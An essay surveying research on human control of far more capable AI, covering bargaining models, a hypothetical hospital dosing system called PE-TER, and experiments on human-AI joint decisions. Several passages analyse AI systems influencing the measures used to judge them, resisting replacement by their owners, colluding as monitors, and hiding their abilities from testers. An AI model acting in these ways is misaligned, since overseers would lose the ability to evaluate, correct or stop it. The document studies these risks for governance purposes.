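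Rost calls a difference in capability *radical* when overseers can no longer judge the system's performance well enough for the usual controls to work. Central bank staff know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the difference isn't radical, because legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. One of these controls can be weak while the others stay strong. Rost argues that a radical difference weakens them all together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge for themselves.

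Suppose a hospital has three checks on PE-TER, and each misses one serious fault in five. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same fault 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same summary of PE-TER's work, and their misses all come from failures of that summary, they miss the same 20% of faults and protect patients no better than one check would.

One can object that Rost's standards guarantee his result. He takes them from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, and applies them to a system he defines as far beyond human abilities. Rost answers that he hasn't rigged the standards, because existing institutions get mixed results when judged by them. That is only a partial answer, because humans run all those institutions, so their results don't show that a superintelligence could ever pass.

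### What a sufficient check would need

If a system is faster and more capable than its overseers, a check that requires them to out-argue it will fail when they need it most. Time limits avoid this problem. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but only for six months. A hospital could similarly have its pharmacy stop accepting PE-TER's orders every six months unless a committee renewed its permission. If the committee was too slow to decide, PE-TER would lose its power instead of keeping it.

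Rome's arrangement also depended on dictators who cared about their reputations and feared the consequences of staying on. An AI system might not respond to either pressure. Rost considers what else could make a very capable system accept correction. It might want to, perhaps because it had concluded that keeping people's trust was worthwhile, but then people would again be relying on its goodwill, which is Sparrow's complaint. Or its design might leave it no way around the controls, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a very capable system, and this is the largest gap in the case for checked power.

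The overseers also need evidence that the system can't shape, because a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. For example, nurses could count major bleeds without consulting PE-TER, and a laboratory outside the hospital could audit the count. Such evidence is much harder to get for a system that manages an economy, since people would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

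Rost suggests that several AI systems could check each other, which would reduce the danger of a single failure. This might make people safer without making them free. Villagers who are safe only because two warlords fear each other have no control over either warlord. To avoid domination, people would need some power of their own over the balance between the AI systems.

Checking each decision separately can also miss a gradual loss of control. Legislatures may give a successful system new tasks one at a time, each for good reasons. In a crisis, the system may exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because it did well. Or the boundaries of its task may be too vague to enforce. If PE-TER began with doses, moved on to choosing drugs and then decided who got a hospital bed, every step might be an improvement, but the committee might eventually be afraid to refuse renewal.

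### Surgeons, lawyers and guardians

People already accept relationships in which one party is far more capable and holds great power over the other. They do so under conditions, which vary somewhat between legal systems:

| Relationship | Consent | Exit | Accountability | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and surgeon | Normally needed before the operation | Until the anaesthetic takes effect | Courts and licensing bodies | To the patient's health |
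| Client and lawyer | Usually needed | Usually at any time | Courts and professional bodies | Strict, with rules on conflicts of interest |
| Ward and guardian | Often absent | Usually only through a court | Usually a court | To the ward's interests |
| Patient and PE-TER | Only if the hospital asks | To a hospital without PE-TER | Through the hospital and the company | Only if the hospital or the company owes it |

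No single condition makes these relationships acceptable. When the weaker party has fewer ways to protect herself, other people have to do more to protect her. A patient under anaesthetic cannot leave or object, so her earlier consent has to limit what the surgeon may do, and other people in the room have to be able to report what happened. Consent would not be enough by itself, since a patient who agrees to a knee operation has not agreed to anything else the surgeon might do. A person under guardianship may not have consented and may have no practical way to leave, so the guardian needs close supervision and a strict duty of loyalty.

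A professional's power over a client is also limited to part of the client's life. A surgeon, for example, has no say over a patient's marriage or vote, and may be the patient's student in an evening class. This limit is easy to overlook because it applies to nearly every professional. If a superintelligence were more capable than people in every part of life, there would be no part in which they could meet it as equals.

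*Fiduciary* theories of government treat the state like a guardian, whose authority rests on a duty to act for its people's benefit. Rost finds these theories the most open to AI in government, because they do not require people to have chosen whoever serves them. But people must still be able to judge how well an AI system serves them and to withdraw its powers, and they could lose both abilities if the system is much more capable than they are.

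### Which norms transfer to AI

Earp and colleagues ask which expectations people can carry over from human relationships to AI systems. They sort these expectations by function, including care, exchange and hierarchy. In a good hierarchy, both sides have a stake in the outcome and suit their roles. The subordinate carries out reasonable instructions well, and the superior earns trust, partly by taking responsibility for difficult decisions. For example, a theatre director may overrule an actor, but also wants the play to succeed and must answer for it if it fails.

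Competence transfers most easily to AI systems. An AI system could explain things more patiently than many human teachers and might be more consistent than a human manager. A system with no welfare has no stake in the ordinary sense, though it can have goals that somebody gave it. Responsibility may not transfer either, and Earp and colleagues leave open whether a system without it could have genuine authority. They expect that people may defer to a competent system anyway. Pupils might come to feel they ought to obey a good AI teacher, and this informal authority could grow without anyone deciding to grant it.

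Loyalty does not carry over well from human relationships to AI systems. A nanny works for the parents, but she may come to care about the child for the child's own sake, and decent parents will ease the parting if she leaves. A chatbot's caring behaviour can end when the user stops paying or the provider changes the software, and the provider has no similar reason to ease the loss. If patients need loyalty from PE-TER, the law has to put the duty on the company and the hospital, for instance by forbidding them to tune its recommendations for profit. They also have to be the ones held accountable, since PE-TER has nothing a penalty could take away.

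Consent can transfer, and Earp and colleagues suggest a strong form of this. A competent user could authorise a system in advance to overrule them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. The patient could tell PE-TER to ignore any later request for a drug that had harmed them before. The patient would then be using the system's power themselves, provided they could revoke the instruction while thinking clearly. Someone would have to judge whether they were thinking clearly, and if PE-TER did, the patient's freedom to change their mind would again depend on the system.

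Norms about hierarchy between people change, so they don't give a fixed standard for relations between people and AI systems. Doctors once expected patients to do as they were told, and many now expect to share decisions with them. Reinecke and Earp report that Americans in an earlier survey expected much more hierarchy between a boss and an employee than between siblings, and that people judged refusing a reasonable order to be worse where they expected more hierarchy. They propose similar surveys about AI, and suggest that people may be especially wary of AI in dominant roles. Such surveys could show which inequalities people will tolerate, but people may tolerate some of them because they have become used to being dominated.

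Whether people can avoid an AI system depends heavily on the market. A patient can avoid PE-TER by going to another hospital, unless every hospital has bought it. Earp and colleagues note that people can increasingly run capable models on their own computers, where no provider can change them. This removes much of the provider's power over the user, but it leaves the user with a system that may be far more capable than they are and no company to hold responsible when it goes wrong.

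## A bargaining model of what people can refuse

Patients who can leave for a hospital without PE-TER benefit even if they stay, because a hospital that could lose them has a reason to offer better terms. Economists analyse this kind of leverage with bargaining theory. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses it to ask how well humanity as a whole could do in a deal with AI systems far more capable than people.

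### What an agreement guarantees

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the gains from an agreement. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement, and its gain is whatever the agreement gives it beyond that. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. A party can refuse any agreement that gives it less than its disagreement point, but it has no guarantee of getting more than that.

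Suppose a farmer earns 10 a year from a field beside a river. A factory then opens upstream. If the two don't agree on how to use the water, the farmer earns 4 and the factory 8. If they do agree, they earn 16 between them, 4 more than the 12 they would earn otherwise. Nash's solution splits the extra 4 equally, so the farmer gets 6 and the factory 10. Both do better than they would without a deal, but the farmer still earns 4 less than before the factory came. If the factory also has more bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer, a weighted version of the solution might leave the farmer with only 5.

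The farmer's 10 is the *no-interaction baseline*, what the farmer would have if the two had never met. Mohseni's argument depends on the gap between this baseline and the disagreement point. A peaceful agreement that both sides willingly accept can still leave one of them worse off than before.

### Mohseni's model

Biologists call a relationship *mutualistic* if both partners do better than they would alone. Mohseni asks when the relationship between people and AI would be mutualistic, treating each population as a single party. The two parties divide one unit of resources. The model requires AI systems only to act as if they pursue goals, not to have experiences.

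| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that people hold |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) |
| κ | The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources |
| x̄ | Upkeep share, which people must hold for the AI to be fully productive |
| θ | The AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people hold less than x̄ |
| α | The AI's care for people, from 0 to 1 |
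| δ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if there is no agreement |
| γ | Output the AI loses if there is no agreement, as a fraction of its potential output |

The payoffs are:

- People's payoff = 1 − e^(−s × x)
- AI's output = κ × (1 − x) if x is at least x̄, and θ × κ × (1 − x) if it is less
- AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's output + α × people's payoff

Each extra unit of resources helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people held all resources at a productivity of 1, which gave them a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They get the same payoff whenever s × x = 1, so their break-even share is 1/s. The upkeep share is the share needed to sustain the human labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in exchange for something.

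### When both sides can gain

Suppose resources in human hands are 5 times as productive as before AI, so people need a share of 1/5 to be as well off as they were. The AI needs people to hold a share of 0.3 to stay fully productive. It doesn't care about people, and it loses nothing if they fail to agree (α and γ are both 0). Its capability, κ, is 100.

If θ is 0.5, the AI would produce 50 by holding everything itself and 70 by leaving people a share of 0.3. Leaving them any share between 0.3 and 0.5 makes both sides better off. If θ is 0.8, the AI would produce 80 alone, so it would be worse off leaving people 0.3 and producing 70. A share of 0.25 would still be enough for people, but it is below the upkeep share, so the AI would produce only 60. No division then benefits both sides. The limit is θ = 0.7, which is 1 minus the larger of the upkeep share (0.3) and the smallest share people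 would accept (0.2).

Capability cancels out of this comparison. Raising κ to 1,000 makes every output ten times larger but leaves the limit at 0.7. An AI could become much more capable and still have to offer people good terms, provided it depended on them as much as before.

At full independence (θ = 1), everything people hold is a loss to the AI. People can then stay above their pre-AI payoff of 0.63 only if the AI would lose more than 0.2 of its potential output without an agreement. If it would lose 0.25, the AI does better by leaving people any share up to 0.25 than by failing to agree. If it would lose only 0.15, people get at most a 0.15 share and a payoff of about 0.53.

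People can impose a loss on the AI without attacking it. The AI's potential output is what it could produce with all the resources, so people who could keep a quarter of them would impose a loss of 0.25. But a relationship that rests only on such losses isn't mutualistic, because the AI would do better if people weren't there.

Dependence and imposed costs add up. At θ = 0.8, a cost of 0.15 would reduce the AI's fallback from 80 to 65. The AI would then do better by leaving people 0.3 and producing 70, although neither dependence nor the cost would have been enough by itself.

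### Being needed is not enough

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, they may reach a different one. In the example, even an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would leave people 0.3 while θ is below 0.7, because it needs them to have that much. If the upkeep share were only 0.1, the AI could offer 0.1, which gives people a payoff of 0.39, and they would accept if they would get even less without an agreement. This could happen even if the AI produced nothing without them.

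Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides without any care from the AI was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining led to such a deal in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

People also lose leverage when several groups can supply the AI with the same thing, because the groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one computed case, an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on, such as chips, and stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI to have an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Competition among AI systems for human partners raises people's share, but to no more than 1 − θ.

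### How much the AI would have to care

An independent AI that faces no costs will keep people above their old level only if it cares about them. In the example, leaving them their break-even share takes 0.2κ from its output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. For the AI to do this willingly, α must be at least 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.63):

| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum care (α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
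| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

The exact values mean little, because they depend on the units of the two payoffs. The trend towards perfect care depends on Mohseni's premise of "insatiable goals", which is that the value of more resources to the AI grows without limit compared with their value to people. If the AI's goal gave it no greater use for resources as it became more capable, the minimum would stay at 0.24.

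Care might also die out. Suppose some AI systems leave people 0.2 and others leave them nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. The uncaring systems will take over unless their expected loss to penalties is at least 0.2. Monitors who catch half of them and confiscate 30% of their resources impose an expected loss of only 0.15. Confiscating half would raise it to 0.25, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the same AI population and the uncaring ones catch nobody, the expected loss falls below 0.2 once more than a fifth of the systems are uncaring.

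### Refusing before it is too late

People can refuse to let AI become more capable while it still depends on them, and they have reason to refuse if they expect a worse deal afterwards. Some later division might be better for both sides than stopping, but the AI can't credibly promise it, because by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* likewise argues that rapid increases in AI capabilities would make it hard for the two sides to strike credible bargains.

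People must also know when to refuse. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by hiding its abilities, as long as this takes little effort and testers are unlikely to detect it. In Mohseni's model, even well-aligned systems do better by hiding their abilities under these conditions, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore recommends that people not base the decision to stop an AI on capability alone, and that they secure commitments while they still have leverage.

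### From populations to one decision

None of these numbers applies directly to Dr. Parker and PE-TER, because the two aren't dividing resources and PE-TER may have no goals of its own. If an AI system is only a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party, and α becomes how much they care about everyone else. Dr. Parker's bargaining partner would then be the hospital or the company that sells PE-TER.

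The disagreement point does still matter, and so does how easily a person can be replaced. As the earlier example of mutual vetoes showed, Dr. Parker's veto gives her much more power if a deadlock means monitoring than if it means a full dose. But if she refuses to sign and the hospital can find another doctor in five minutes, her refusal delays it by only five minutes. If all the hospital's doctors refused together, they might force it to change the system. So the medical profession could have great leverage over how hospitals use AI even if each doctor has almost none.

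Leverage is also different from meaningful disagreement, which changes the outcome when the reasons for it are good. A doctor with a strong veto can block a good recommendation as easily as a bad one. A hospital that cares about its patients may listen to a doctor who has no leverage, but she then depends on its goodwill, and theorists of domination object to that dependence. If she and the hospital both want what is best for the patient and disagree only about the facts, they have little to bargain over and need to settle what the evidence shows.

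### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what happens if human leverage shrinks, but assumes that it will shrink. The main premises are that, as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people and people can impose smaller losses on it relative to its output. Mohseni also assumes that people lose more from conflict and that the AI gains bargaining power.

AI systems could plausibly grow more independent of people if AI can eventually do all the work people do and robots can build and maintain its computers. But people might keep finding new tasks that AI systems need them for, in which case θ would stay below 1.

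The premise about costs depends on more than how much the AI produces. A loss of fixed size, such as a fine or a destroyed data centre, matters less to the AI as its output grows. But an AI cut off from all its computers would lose everything, however capable it was. The premise therefore requires that people lose the ability to cut the AI off, or become unable to do so in time, as Wiener feared. That may well happen, but greater output alone would not cause it.

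The starting point also favours the AI. When γ is 0, the AI loses nothing if there is no agreement, as though it could take all the resources without a fight. People now own the land, power stations and chip factories. If they can keep enough of these without the AI's consent, they have leverage even over an AI that doesn't need people.

### Will people stay needed?

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. The argument uses *comparative advantage*, which depends on what else a worker could be doing. Suppose a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. It then makes sense to use the computing for engineering and let the human see the patient. This works as long as computing is scarce. When Smith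 republished the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not guaranteed. If AI's owners can turn energy into ever more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food, so he favours some limits on data centres.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so θ is below 1. In the example, θ would have to be below 0.7. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs. The reply is correct, though Smith already concedes much of it by making an exception for energy. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. If they do, they could live well even on low wages, and the more pressing question is which people own the AI.

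The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, holds that people keep bargaining power at work and in politics when AI complements them. This mostly supports Mohseni's account, because it makes people's power depend on being needed. The results on replaceable suppliers also show that a group can be needed even if no individual member is.

### Can contracts and property rights sustain trade?

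Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes people and advanced AI towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the system has a reason to resist. The two sides are then in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does best by disabling the other first even though both would prefer peace.

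A promise between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then make many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and each would lose future trades by attacking. If an AI system owned property, courts could also take it away.

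This works only if trade is worth more to the AI than what it could seize. Suppose trade with people brings an AI 5 a year, and it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. Trading forever is then worth 50, so the AI has no reason to stop trading and seize 30. If people become less useful and trade brings only 2 a year, trading forever is worth 20, and the AI gains more by seizing the 30. Mohseni makes this objection in general terms, and Salib and Goldstein largely accept it for the most capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect useful trade to last longer than many people think. Even then, the rights they propose would help secure peace, but peace doesn't guarantee that people are better off than before AI.

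Law might still protect people who have nothing to trade. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on what they own if everyone, including AI systems, accepted the same law. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce that law, and if the enforcer is an AI, people depend on its caring about them. This answer is strong if AI systems act as one party, as they do in most of the model. But many AI systems with different goals might want secure property among themselves, and robbing people could weaken a rule that all those systems relied on. People's protection would then depend on whether the systems could agree to exclude them from the rule without endangering one another.

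### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that as people lose influence, AI systems will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. Barnett compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone else's goals. He accepts that people often harm wild animals unintentionally, for example by clearing forests, but argues that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also develop norms protecting the less capable, since newer systems could one day outclass any of them.

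Mohseni agrees that people keep what they had if the AI wants none of it, which is the case δ = 0 in the model. But an AI that outbids people for land and energy makes them poorer even if it isn't hostile. Barnett's analogy counts against his view here, since many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who wanted the land but didn't need the people living on it.

In the comments on Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a negotiated settlement with a stronger party can amount to extortion. Barnett replied that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much value. But under Nash bargaining, creating more total value doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. In the river example, the farmer and the factory together earn more than the farmer did alone, yet the farmer ends up with less.

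Barnett makes a better point in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, where he notes that people could receive less than 1% of world income and still live very well. In Mohseni's model, if AI made resources in human hands 100 times as productive, people would break even with a share of 1%. An AI with limited goals might leave people that share even if it cared about them only slightly. An AI with insatiable goals would still have a use for the last 1%, and people could keep it only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking it.

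## Experiments on judging with a stronger partner

Two parties who disagree only about the facts have little to bargain over. The question is whether they judge better together than the more accurate of them would alone. Psychologists first studied this with pairs of people, and other researchers have since run more than a hundred experiments pairing people with AI systems.

### Two people looking for a faint target

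In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays, one after the other. Each display lasted 85 milliseconds and contained six striped patches in a circle. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display they thought had the odd patch, and then the two learned each other's answers. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. In most versions of the experiment, they then found out which answer was correct.

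*Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell the displays apart. A highly sensitive person spots the odd patch even when its contrast is only slightly different. In 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar sensitivities, the joint answers were more sensitive than the better member's. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* later reported the same for adolescents. Pairs were more sensitive than their better member by an average of 13% among younger adolescents and 25% among older ones.

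Two further experiments tested where the gain came from. In one, the partners in 14 pairs saw each other's choices and learned the correct answer every time, but could not talk. These pairs did no better than their better member. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they still did better than their better member. Talking therefore gave partners information they could not get from each other's choices and track records. Bahrami and colleagues think this information was how confident each person felt about each answer.

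Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the gain with people who never interacted. He paired them only in the analysis and took the more confident person's answer. But on questions that most people got wrong, this rule did worse than the better member of the pair, because people tend to feel confident about answers that others would also give, whether or not those answers are right.

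### When a weaker partner helps

In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) explain the limits of sharing confidence through the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. One umpire may have a strong but unreliable impression, and the other a weak but reliable one. In the model, a person's confidence is the strength of the impression divided by its noise, so the two umpires can feel equally sure for different reasons, and neither can tell from the other's confidence which reason applies.

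Suppose the partners' sensitivities are s1 and s2, and their errors are independent. The best the pair can do depends on what they share:

- If they share only confidence, they can add the two confidences together and choose the answer that the total favours. The pair's sensitivity is then (s1 + s2)/√2. Adding the confidences adds the two sensitivities, but it also adds two sources of noise. These partly cancel out, so the noise grows by a factor of √2.
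- If they share full information, including how reliable each impression is, they can give the more reliable one more weight. The pair's sensitivity is then √(s1² + s2²).

If s1 and s2 are the sensitivities of the stronger and weaker partners, sharing confidence beats the stronger partner alone only when (s1 + s2)/√2 > s1, which simplifies to s2 > (√2 − 1) × s1. The weaker partner therefore needs more than about 0.41 of the stronger one's sensitivity. Sharing full information has no such threshold, because √(s1² + s2²) is never less than s1.

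| Partners' sensitivities | Stronger partner alone | Pair sharing only confidence | Pair sharing full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | 10 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 7.8 | 10.05 |

When the partners are close in ability, sharing confidence is nearly as good as sharing everything. When one is ten times as sensitive as the other, sharing confidence makes the pair over 20% less sensitive than the stronger partner alone, while sharing everything would make it only 0.5% more sensitive.

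Bahrami and colleagues tested the threshold with 11 pairs by secretly adding visual noise to one or both partners' displays. When both partners had the same amount of noise, the pairs again beat their better member. When only one had it, the pairs did not reliably beat their better member, and most pairs below the threshold did worse than that member alone. The results fitted the confidence formula and fell short of what the full-information formula predicted. The researchers could not rule out that partners shared more than confidence and used the extra information badly, but they never heard anyone describe an impression and its reliability separately.

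### From human pairs to a person and an AI system

These formulas can roughly estimate how much a weaker human could add to an AI system. In the earlier illustration, a doctor reads 70% of scans correctly and an AI system 95%. If all the scans are equally hard, the doctor has about 32% of the system's sensitivity, which is below the threshold. The pair would be right about 94% of the time if they combined only their confidence, slightly less often than the system alone, and about 96% of the time with full information. For sharing confidence to help, the doctor would have to be right at least 75% of the time, or 83% if the system were right 99% of the time.

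The threshold may well not carry over to decisions made with AI systems. Bahrami and colleagues called for tests in other kinds of joint decision. Their participants didn't know about the added noise, which changed from trial to trial, so they couldn't discount the partner who had it. A doctor, by contrast, can look up an AI system's record. Under the same model, partners reach the full-information result if they multiply each partner's confidence by that partner's sensitivity before adding the two. A hospital could do this calculation if it had good records for both the doctor and the system.

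As in the earlier examples, a doctor who is weaker than the system overall may add more than the formulas predict if she is stronger on unusual cases, or less if she shares the system's errors.

### Weighting partners too equally

A partner's record helps only if people act on it. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues ran a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China for *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015). Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that 98 men took part in pairs, with 256 trials per pair. Each man first answered alone. When the answers differed, one of the two saw the other's answer and made the final decision. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each man gave his partner and compare it with the best possible weight.

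The men gave each other's judgments nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability, a tendency Mahmoodi and colleagues named the *equality bias*. They did so even when the researchers told them about the gap, and when they could earn money for accurate joint decisions. Weaker partners gave the stronger ones too little weight, and stronger partners gave the weaker ones too much, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*. The results did not differ significantly among the three countries.

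Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, suggest that people may give each other's opinions equal weight to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for the outcome. Avoiding conflict probably matters less with an AI system, because Dr. Parker has no need to spare PE-TER's feelings. But sharing responsibility could matter as much as it does with a human partner. A doctor who expects blame for a missed clot may find it comforting that the system agreed with her. The equality bias is therefore a reason to test how people weight AI systems' opinions, but it isn't enough to predict the results.

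### Taking on an AI system's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that an AI system can change how sure people feel about their own answers. In the study, 270 people in the United States saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 more alone. The system was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of about 80%. Without its help, people were right about 64% of the time.

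Participants always gave their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the system's. Their average confidence moved towards the system's while they worked with it. In the last 40 predictions, which they made without the system, their confidence remained closer to the system's than it had been at the start. Their accuracy did not change. The shift in confidence was about as strong when the system only gave advice as when it made the decision while the person watched.

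Feedback reduced the effect. When participants learned after each prediction whether it was correct, their confidence was not significantly closer to the system's in the last stage than it had been at the start. The effect was also modest to begin with, at about 0.4 standard deviations during the joint stage and 0.3 afterwards. Some of the change could have come from practice, because everyone worked with the AI system in the middle stage and there was no comparison group that made all 120 predictions alone.

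Even a modest shift matters if people use confidence to decide whose answer to follow. A person who is right 64% of the time but feels 80% sure is overconfident. If her average confidence matches the system's, comparing the two will favour her answer too often. In one of the experiment's conditions, the computer chose the more confident party's answer, so any misplaced confidence directly affected the joint decision.

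People also match each other's confidence. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, gave general knowledge tests to 105 pairs. Partners' confidence converged both when they talked and when they saw only each other's answers and confidence ratings. This can be useful, because two people may mean different things by "80% sure", and matching puts their ratings on a common scale. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier findings that matching works best when partners have similar ability, and that the less confident partner usually adjusts more, which makes the pair surer without making it more accurate.

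Two people can adjust to each other, but the AI system in Li and colleagues' experiment had fixed confidence levels, so only the person could adjust. Human pairs also showed an equality bias, in which the stronger partner yielded to the weaker one, sometimes too much. Software has no such tendency unless a developer builds it in, so how much a person's view counts with an AI partner depends on the person and on the rule for settling disagreements.

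### A hundred experiments with AI partners

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, expressed as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

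| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |

On average, people performed better with an AI system than alone, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was the stronger partner, but better than either alone when the people were stronger.

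One set of experiments used AI systems with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People and the system together did better than either alone only when people were more accurate than the system. People detected fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the system's help, which was still below the system alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the system.

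In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. The confidence formula offers another explanation for the hotel review results. If every review was equally hard, people with 55% accuracy had only about a fifth of the system's sensitivity. The formula then predicts 70% accuracy for the pair, almost exactly the actual result. The same calculation for the bird task predicts 85%, well below the actual 90%. Perhaps different birds were difficult for people and for the system, which would have given people a useful clue about when to switch. Two tasks are far too few to confirm either explanation.

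The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but this gain came from only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think AI may help more with creative tasks because it can do the routine parts and leave the rest to people. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between the two.

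These figures describe AI systems from mid-2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well people would do with current ones. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and researchers may have picked tasks that differ from real work. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is stronger is more likely to last. If AI systems have improved on these tasks and people haven't, giving a person the final say will now lower accuracy on more of them.

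### When a pair can still beat both members

A person can contribute to a decision made with a stronger AI system if she knows things it doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each party a set of clues, some of which they share. The *overlap* is the fraction of the AI system's clues that the person already has. A perfect reasoner would count every clue once and could never do worse by hearing from the system. But people tend to treat the system's answer as new evidence even when it rests partly on clues they already have, so they count those clues twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*.

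The invented numbers in the table show how many clues the person's final estimate is worth if all clues are equally informative and nobody has any other information.

| Person's clues | AI's clues | Shared clues | Worth if she counts each clue once | Worth if she counts shared clues twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 62 |
| 40 | 50 | 38 | 52 | 49 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 42 | 38 |
| 40 | 400 | 36 | 404 | 378 |

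When the AI system has 50 clues and shares 20 of them with the person, she does better than either would alone, even though she double-counts the shared clues. When they share 38, she does slightly worse than the system would alone. When the system has only 10 clues and she already has 8 of them, seeing its answer makes her judgment worse. When the system has 400 clues, she has only four that it lacks, and double-counting hurts her judgment far more than those four clues help it.

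Amin and colleagues derive three patterns from the full model. At low overlap, an AI system always improves the person's decisions, and the pair outperforms either member alone until the system becomes very capable. At intermediate overlap, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the pair the best option, and a very strong one performs best alone. At high overlap, the pair is never the best option. In all three patterns, AI alone eventually performs best if the system keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

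They argue that overlap depends mostly on the field and stays fairly stable as AI systems improve, because a better system finds more clues in the same evidence. The overlap could change if the system gained new kinds of evidence, for example from a camera at the bedside.

Two mediocre judges can be very useful together if their errors rarely overlap. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both results are positive and the errors are independent, the chance is 83%. Two positive results could therefore justify treatment when one might not.

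The person in this model at least knows how accurate the AI system is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what happens when she doesn't, as when a hospital has just installed a new version. They look for a way of using the system's output that is guaranteed to improve on her own judgment. This is a lower bar than beating both parties. If she knew exactly how the system's predictions related to the truth, almost any new information in them would help. If she doesn't, she can be sure of a gain when two conditions hold:

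- The system's predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth.
- Its errors are not positively correlated with hers. For example, it might tend to guess too low when she guesses too high.

If the person's and the system's errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is still possible, but only if the covariance between their errors is below a certain limit. That limit is the system's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of variation in the person's judgments that is noise. If the minimum is 0.5 and 40% of the variation is noise, the limit is 0.2. For a better expert with only 10% noise, it is 0.05. A more skilled person therefore needs a system whose errors are less like her own before she can rely on it safely.

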